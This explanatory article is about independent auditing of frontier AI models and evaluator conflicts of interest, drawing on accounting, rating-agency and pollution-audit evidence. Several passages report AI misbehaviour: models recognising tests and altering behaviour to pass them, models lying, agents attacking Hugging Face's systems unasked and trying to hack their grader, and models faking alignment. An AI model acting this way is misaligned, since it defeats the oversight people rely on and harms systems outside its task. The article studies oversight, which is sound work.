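# Independent Auditing of Frontier AI and Conflicts of Interest Among Evaluators

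## What an independent audit of a frontier AI model is

An independent audit of a frontier AI model is a check, by people outside the company that built the model, on whether the company's safety claims are true and its safety practices meet a stated standard. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and a developer is a company that trains and releases one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Before each release, the developer decides whether the model is safe enough, who gets it first and what safeguards go with it. It usually also publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks and the tests behind those findings. The developer writes that report, chooses what goes into it, and makes money if the release goes ahead.

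Auditing would add an outside judgement to this sequence, but much of it is still only planned. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing as they define it did not yet exist. They did count at least one recent review as an early example at the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade how much confidence an audit can support.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

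An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. If a model turns out to be good at hacking, the developer may make it refuse hacking requests from the general public. If it lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

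Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to make evaluation results meaningful outside the particular setting of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. Even a perfect test would leave open questions about the developer that nobody can answer by prompting a model, such as whether it released the same version that the tester saw, whether it ran ten tests and reported only the best four, and whether anyone acted on a bad result.

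Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. By "verify" they mean confirming one specific thing, such as how much computing power a training run used. The standards can come from regulation, industry practice or the developer's own published policies. Both verification and evaluation depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which might include training records, internal risk assessments, decision logs and interviews with staff. They compare this to an audit of company accounts, where the system card corresponds to the financial statement, and the safeguards and security measures correspond to the internal controls that an accountant would test.

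One reason to audit the company as well as the product is that a developer can run a model internally without ever selling it. A tester who sees only the public product learns nothing about that use. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part as if it stood for the whole.

In May 2026, the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section covered the risks of models speeding up AI research itself, and METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support its argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's complaint was that Anthropic had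 not shown what it claimed to have shown, which does not mean that the model was dangerous. A tester with access only to the model could not have noticed this problem.

Developers have a looser vocabulary for outside work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body of the large developers, lists three functions for it:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment, by re-running tests, reviewing the method or following the argument from the results to the safety conclusion.
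- Robustness means that outsiders apply methods of their own choosing, including attempts to break the safeguards.
- Supplementation means that outsiders bring specialist knowledge or extra hands during busy periods.

An evaluator who does only supplementary work may be very useful, but the Frontier Model Forum describes this work as less about evaluating safety claims. Its report also does not cover wider auditing practice. Brundage and colleagues point out that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Readers may therefore not be able to tell whether those evaluators checked anything.

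Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk. The first is intentional misuse, where criminals or states use a model for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. The second is unintended behaviour, which causes harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted and ranges from an agent deleting critical files to systems that resist human control. The third is information security, which covers sabotage and the theft of the model or customers' data. The fourth, which they call emergent social phenomena, includes emotional dependence on chatbots, AI-induced psychosis and the facilitation of self-harm. They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found that it covered all of them except cases that involved no frontier model and cases without very significant harm. They deliberately left out slower changes,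 such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

Existing rules cover the social category least. According to the same paper's comparison, the frontier AI laws of California and New York omit it, and developers' own policies include it only in part. An auditor who checked a company only against current law and the company's own promises could therefore miss much of what audits are meant to catch under this plan.

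### Who counts as independent

People in product testing and certification sort reviews by who carries them out. In a first-party review, the developer checks its own model. A system card is first-party work, even where it quotes outsiders. In a second-party review, the model is checked by someone with an interest as a buyer or user, such as a bank that tests it before signing a contract. A third-party review is done by a person or organization that neither makes the model nor is involved in buying or using it.

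A third-party reviewer is outside the company that made the model but may still have a conflict of interest. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's models. As direct competitors, each had something to gain from an unflattering assessment, or perhaps from a lenient one that the other would return. Brundage and colleagues at one point treat "third party" and "free of conflicts of interest" as the same thing, but it is safer to distinguish them.

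The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993 that a conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence a professional's judgement about the primary interest they have to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined it in 2009 as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of such undue influence.

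Under either wording, a conflict of interest exists as soon as the circumstances that create it do. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has one even if every prescription she writes is right. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict therefore doesn't accuse them of misconduct, and they can't refute it by saying they weren't biased. Defining conflicts by circumstances is practical because outsiders can see a shareholding or a contract, but they can't see whether a judgement was biased, and often the person who made it can't tell either.

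Developers have the plainest conflict. Brundage and colleagues call it structural: the same company competes on speed and market position and also decides when its own system is too risky to release, and this can put pressure on safety staff to narrow their work or sign off early. But the other parties to the argument have interests too:

- Developers train the models, decide on release and control what outsiders may see.
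- Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, test models and review developers' claims, and depend on developers for access.
- Commercial evaluators, such as the security firm Irregular and the consulting firm Accenture, do similar work as a business.
- Government institutes, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release in cooperation with the developers.
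- Investors want to know what risks they are buying into, and they profit when a release sells.
- Customers, including companies and public agencies, need to know whether they can rely on a model, and may want it before their competitors have it.
- Consumer and civil-society groups speak for people who bear the harm when something goes wrong, and they can carry out evaluations themselves.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

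Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight to audits by governments. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the pace of the industry, and that a single institution in charge of all AI oversight would hold too much power. Under their plan, public authorities would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already carry out outside assessments and would presumably do more of them under this plan. The paper states that contributors need not endorse all of it and do not speak for their employers. Their position is a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, but it does not affect whether the argument is sound. A better reason for hesitation is that, according to the paper, the British and American institutes have found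 safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Governments can evidently do some of this work, but it is less clear whether they can do it for every frontier developer, and for whole companies as well as models.

### From GPT-4 to the pledges of September 2026

Outside testing of frontier models started informally. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and there was no formal agreement that its findings would affect the release. The team became METR around the end of 2023, and METR has since made clear that this work was not an audit.

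Governments came next, with Britain launching its institute in November 2023 and the United States setting up its own soon afterwards. Both went on to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. The evidence included test results, the observed behaviour of deployed models and information about safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first basic-level audits. By January 2026 a group of evaluators had formed the AI Evaluator Forum and issued a first standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. Adoption is voluntary, and evaluators who adopt the standard answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest.

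The question became pressing in the summer of 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Other developers, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. The OpenAI agents were being tested at the time, so a check limited to finished products just before release would have come too late.

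On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive responded with an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and proposed three steps. The first was for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with ongoing, "employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. The second and third steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic already published hundreds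 of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, identified this as the limit of all such documents.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators "a great idea" the same day and wrote that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and outlined no specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The same article notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible public share sale, so the company had a commercial interest in both looking careful and moving fast. At the end of September six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, signed a White House document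 that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

In October, Anthropic acted on its pledge by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI had only promised a matching arrangement at that point, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation cover auditing and embedded evaluators as separate principles.

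Anthropic also published four conditions that an outside evaluator should meet. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists them as expertise, including the ability to notice when a test has failed because the model is only pretending to be aligned; independence from the developer; access that extends to training and safeguards; and freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that independence means owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The list is sensible, but Anthropic both wrote it and picked the evaluator. Reuters reports that experts have raised concerns about both Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

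## How a financial stake changes an evaluator's judgement

Accounting research offers a simple way to work out how much a conflict of interest reduces an audit's value to its reader. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, as judged by the market, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is broader but harder to use in calculations. DeAngelo's definition has the advantage of separating failure to discover a breach from failure to report it.

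### Finding a fault and reporting it

The probability that two things both happen is a product:

audit quality = P(the auditor finds the fault) × P(the auditor reports it, having found it)

Expertise and access to non-public information raise the first factor, and independence raises the second.

Three hypothetical evaluators examine an AI model with a serious fault. An expert with a financial stake in the release has deep access and finds the fault 80% of the time, but reports it in only half of those cases. An outsider with little access finds it 30% of the time and nearly always reports it. An independent expert has the same access as the first expert and is as candid as the outsider. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

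| Evaluator | Finds the fault | Reports it once found | Audit quality | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a stake | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 13% |
| Outsider with little access | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 15% |
| Independent expert with deep access | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 6% |

The last column shows how likely a model is to have a serious fault when the evaluator has reported none. It assumes that one model in five has such a fault and that evaluators never report a fault that isn't there. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) defends the second assumption for accounting, arguing that an auditor whose sample wrongly suggests an error will keep sampling until the mistake becomes clear.

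Write p for the chance of a fault before the audit and Q for audit quality. A clean report can come about in two ways. Either the model has a fault that the evaluator missed or hid, which has probability p(1 − Q), or the model has no fault, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(fault | clean report) = p(1 − Q) / [p(1 − Q) + (1 − p)]

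- For the expert with a stake, p(1 − Q) is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.8) is about 0.13.
- For the outsider, it is 0.2 × 0.715 = 0.143, and 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.8) is about 0.15.
- For the independent expert, it is 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048, and 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.8) is about 0.06.

Simunic and Stein use the same formula with the power of the auditor's tests in place of Q. Using Q allows for the possibility that an auditor finds a problem but doesn't report it.

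On these numbers, the expert with a stake is still slightly more useful than the outsider. She would be less useful only if she reported fewer than about 36% of the faults she found. A rule that excluded everyone with a tie to the developer and left only people without access could therefore make clean reports less informative. But a reader who mistook her for an independent expert would put the remaining risk at 6% when it was 13%. Such mistakes are easy to make because readers cannot watch the audit. Simunic and Stein argue that shareholders and creditors rely on the audit firm's brand name instead.

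In this example, the conflict of interest makes only clean reports less credible. If someone who profits from a release reports a serious fault, there is little reason to discount the report. When competitors assess each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, the assumption that evaluators raise no false alarms becomes doubtful, so reports of faults need checking too.

### When silence pays

Whether an auditor reports a problem depends partly on what it stands to lose by reporting it or by staying silent. In DeAngelo's argument, as Simunic and Stein summarise it, auditing a company gets cheaper with experience, so audit firms competing for a new client bid below cost in the first year and recover the loss through later fees that exceed their costs. They lose this later profit, known as client-specific quasi-rents, if the client unexpectedly changes auditors, which gives the client bargaining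 power.

The auditor also has other clients, who may leave if they learn that it covered something up. DeAngelo treats the profit from those clients as a "collateral bond" against cheating. A purely self-interested auditor reports a fault when

c × L > V

where c is the chance that someone later discovers the auditor's silence, L is what the auditor would then lose, and V is the value of the business that it puts at risk by reporting. Suppose the client is worth $2 million to the auditor. If the auditor has $30 million of other business and would lose all of it, it should report whenever the chance of discovery exceeds one in fifteen. If it has only $2.5 million of other business, the chance has to exceed 80%. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent.

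Courts can increase L. Rothenberg points out that negligent auditors in the United States may have to compensate investors, while in some other countries legal liability hardly exists and auditors mainly risk their reputations. The terms of payment can increase V. *Equilibrium Analysis of Optimal Audit Contracts* models contracts in which the fee depends on the verdict. In some circumstances, banning such contracts makes an informative audit possible in equilibrium when it otherwise would not be.

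Among other objections to DeAngelo's theory, Simunic and Stein argued that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing and that the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach was very vague. Reputation may also matter less than the theory requires. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection did not rely on investors, auditors or the securities regulator, and that employees, the media and industry regulators played important parts. Access to information and monetary rewards made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle, while reputational incentives generally seemed weak, except for journalists in large cases. The sample presumably leaves out frauds that auditors stopped before anyone reported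 them, so it may understate how useful auditors were.

The condition looks hard to meet in frontier AI. There are few developers, so an evaluator that loses one loses much of its possible work. For a non-profit, V may consist more of model access than of fees. Discovery is also unlikely while outsiders don't know what the evaluator saw. L depends on whether other developers would drop an evaluator for being lenient. Companies that need investors have a reason to want a credible auditor. Simunic and Stein note, for example, that a bank may charge more for a loan, or refuse it, if the accounts are unaudited. It is less clear that a developer faces any comparable penalty for choosing a weak evaluator.

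### Bias that the evaluator does not notice

Many psychologists think honest self-deception is more common than deliberate corruption, in which an auditor sees a fault, weighs the consequences and says nothing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far their conflicts have compromised them.

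If this is right, a stake lowers both factors in DeAngelo's formula. An evaluator who has persuaded herself that a worrying result is harmless believes she has nothing to report. If the stake cut the expert's chance of recognising the fault from 0.8 to 0.6, her audit quality would drop from 0.40 to 0.30, about the outsider's level. Higher penalties would not help much, because she doesn't think she is hiding anything.

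Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set a partisan role aside when they have a reason to. They put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same material about a company that was for sale. The buyer and the seller each announced what they thought it was worth, and their agents endorsed or revised the figure. Each agent then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. For this valuation, agents were told to be as impartial as possible and earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million.

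On average, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. Both groups had some idea that their roles had affected their valuations, but they underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their figure by $0.89 million, but their average was $3.6 million above the professors' value. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' value.

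The experimenters also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 in "future business" if the client chose to award it. The type of payment had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations, but it did affect their public reports. Only 17% of the agents who could receive future business endorsed their client's figure unchanged, compared with about half of the others. Two-thirds of the revisions these agents suggested moved the figure further in the client's favour.

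In a further experiment with 112 people, every agent got the flat $9, so none gained anything by favouring the client. Their private valuations still averaged $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. It also made no significant difference whether agents never met their client, sat next to the client and exchanged only paperwork, or spent a few minutes getting acquainted first. The agents were also overconfident, as 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and 25% were right.

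Moore and colleagues conclude that working for one side shapes private beliefs more than money does. The effect of working for one side is well supported, so a flat fee is not enough to make an evaluator neutral. The comparison with money is weaker because the pay experiment had only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and pay, and the sums were a few dollars. An evaluator whose employer depends on a contract has much more at stake. The agents had also committed themselves publicly before they gave their private figures, and Moore and colleagues accept that some may have just wanted to be consistent.

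### Whether professionals do better

Because auditors, unlike buyers' agents, are supposed to be impartial, Moore and colleagues also ran an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, who had five years' experience on average. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, and years of experience made no difference.

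The gap of eight percentage points is not huge, but it came from a small change in the wording of a hypothetical case, with no real client and no fee. The participants also had reason to guard against bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. However, the cases had no agreed right answer, so the experiment shows that the two groups differed but not which of them was wrong.

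Forensic psychology provides stronger evidence. Murrie and Boccaccini offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop in exchange for paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports that 108 experts reviewed the same offenders' files and scored the offenders on two widely used risk scales. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The bias was much larger on the more subjective scale, according to the association's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

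That last finding probably matters for AI, where evaluations also vary in how much judgement they require. Counting how many hacking tasks a model completes takes fairly little judgement, although someone still has to choose the tasks. Deciding whether a developer's evidence supports its claim that a risk is low takes a great deal of judgement, and audits consist largely of such decisions.

Moore and colleagues think the most serious limitation of their experiments is that no participant faced punishment for fraud, whereas a working auditor may face lawsuits, inspections and the loss of a career. They answer that the pressures towards bias are immediate, while those towards accuracy are distant and uncertain. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. Experiments like these also ask one person for a quick judgement. A real audit may involve a team, review by colleagues that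 might catch the bias, and months of contact with the client that might make it worse. The size of the effect at work is better judged from field evidence, such as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat and comparisons of industry-funded drug trials with others.

Some field evidence makes auditors look much better than the experiments do. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, describe the accuracy of American audit opinions as extraordinarily high. They estimate the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements, which correct significant errors in company accounts, at about 0.025% of the annual average market value. They contrast this with official inspections, which found deficiencies in 46% of the audits examined.

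Accurate opinions are weak evidence that an auditor is independent. If only 5% of companies had serious errors in their accounts, an auditor who approved everything would be right 95% of the time. In the example above, the expert with a stake hides half of what she finds, yet 87% of her clean reports are correct. To learn how conflicts affect auditors, researchers have to look at the cases in which something was wrong, and some of those never become public.

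### Disclosing the conflict

The usual remedy is to tell the reader about the conflict. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure, and evaluators who adopt AEF-1 also disclose their conflicts. In principle, readers can then correct their estimates and put the risk after the conflicted expert's clean report at 13% instead of 6%. This works only if readers make roughly the right correction and disclosure doesn't make the evaluator behave worse.

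*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which 147 students played advisers or estimators. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jars for about ten seconds from three feet away, while the advisers could examine them closely and then send the estimators a suggested value. In one group, the advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when it was too high, and the estimators learned of this in only one of those two groups.

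| | Advisers paid for accuracy | Advisers paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Advisers paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by another $4. The estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, which was not a statistically significant change. Their errors grew significantly. Their pay fell, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

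Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The warning may also do little good. In another experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read a vague notice that the source "may have been trying" to influence them. None of these warnings had a significant effect, and the students' answers followed the figure they had seen.

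Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. He and his colleagues therefore ran a second study in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. But advisers with a conflict still exaggerated more when it was disclosed. For houses that had sold for about $190,000, they suggested $255,394 on average with disclosure and $236,137 without it. According to Cain, disclosure affected the two sides' earnings much as it had in the coin study. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein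 and Moore, 2011) reported further experiments on strategic exaggeration and moral licensing.

Later researchers have asked how far these results depend on the set-up. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure could still make the problem worse, but that it might be unnecessary where advisers competed for clients. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, studied advisers who gave good advice and still had to disclose a conflict. In six experiments with 1,766 participants, people thought worse of these advisers' character even when they had all the information needed to judge the advice. A careful evaluator who discloses a conflict could lose readers' trust in the same way.

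*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the disagreement over disclosure's perverse effects. Some experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce these effects. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was one of the original experimenters and has a reputation to defend, but the objection is reasonable. It also applies to AI evaluation, where a reader usually has a clean report, a line about the evaluator's funding and no way to tell how much the funding influenced the report.

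## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Removing it usually requires changing who chooses and pays the evaluator, and in most industries the organisation under review does both. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

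### How a client-pays arrangement works

A company that needs an audit approaches one or more auditors and picks one. It can compare their prices and expertise, and ask around about how strict they are. The company and the auditor agree on a fee. After the audit, the auditor delivers the report to the company, and often to a regulator or investors. A year later, the company decides whether to hire the same auditor again.

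An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor can influence the auditor without making a threat. An auditor with an unwelcome finding knows that the developer can hire someone else next year without giving a reason. If the developer switches, outsiders can't easily tell whether the finding was the cause.

Client choice can make a whole market lenient even if no auditor changes a verdict. Suppose strict auditors report a fault to 40% of their clients each year and lenient ones to 10%. Clients who get a bad report pick a new auditor at random, so half of them end up with a strict one and half with a lenient one. The others stay with their auditor. Strict auditors then lose 20% of their clients to lenient ones each year, while lenient auditors lose only 5% of theirs to strict ones. If each group starts with half the clients, the strict auditors' share falls until it settles at a fifth. In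 general, if strict auditors report faults at a rate s and lenient ones at a rate l, the strict auditors' share settles at l / (s + l).

A lenient auditor can also charge less than an honest one. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor who has agreed on the result in advance can save money by skipping the measurements.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

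Under the scheme's safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

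The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new arrangement, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
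- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. These auditors didn't know anyone might check them. The table covers particulate matter, a form of air pollution, from the plants' boilers. It shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor would put an invented figure to pass without attracting attention.

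| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Where plants chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of these readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

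Several audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the fund paid them. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new scheme. It is also hard to reconcile with the honest self-deception that Moore and colleagues describe, since a firm that measures properly for one customer and invents figures for another presumably knows what it is doing. Deliberate misreporting seems to have been the main problem in Gujarat, and it responded strongly to incentives.

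About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement were also polluting less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a slight breach, but it ordered or threatened this in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also increase the estimated reduction, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

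Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could still choose, auditors would still win business with a reputation for leniency. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, auditors would still have a reason to skip it. We therefore couldn't expect the Gujarat results from an AI scheme that adopted only central payment.

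The repeat readings would be the hardest part to copy for AI audits. Another laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same method, and someone could re-run a test of an AI model's hacking ability if the developer kept the same version available. But there is no equivalent check on a judgement that a developer's safety argument is sound. The Gujarat study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that auditors and checkers might have started to collude later.

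### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Their work is closer to AI auditing, because years can pass before anyone knows whether a judgement was right. The borrower, known as the issuer, normally pays for the rating, but investors used to pay instead. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

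*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those that probably brought in higher fees or had lower credit quality. Jiang and colleagues found an average increase of about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

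*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after they started charging issuers, and reinterpreted their higher ratings as more informative. One possible reason is that a paying client tells the agency more. If so, payment by the client may affect DeAngelo's two factors in opposite ways, making an auditor more likely to find a fault but less likely to report it. The pattern across bonds still suggests that fees had some influence on ratings, but the effect that Jiang and colleagues measured is modest and far less serious than the invented readings in Gujarat.

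Many policymakers have seen competition as the remedy for poor credit ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, with much faster growth in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest investors demanded.

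Their ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch had grown, which suggests that the decline did not arise because default was harder to predict there.

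One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that competition cuts agencies' future profits, so a good reputation is worth less and agencies have less reason to protect it. In DeAngelo's terms, the collateral bond is smaller. Another explanation is that issuers shop around for a better rating.

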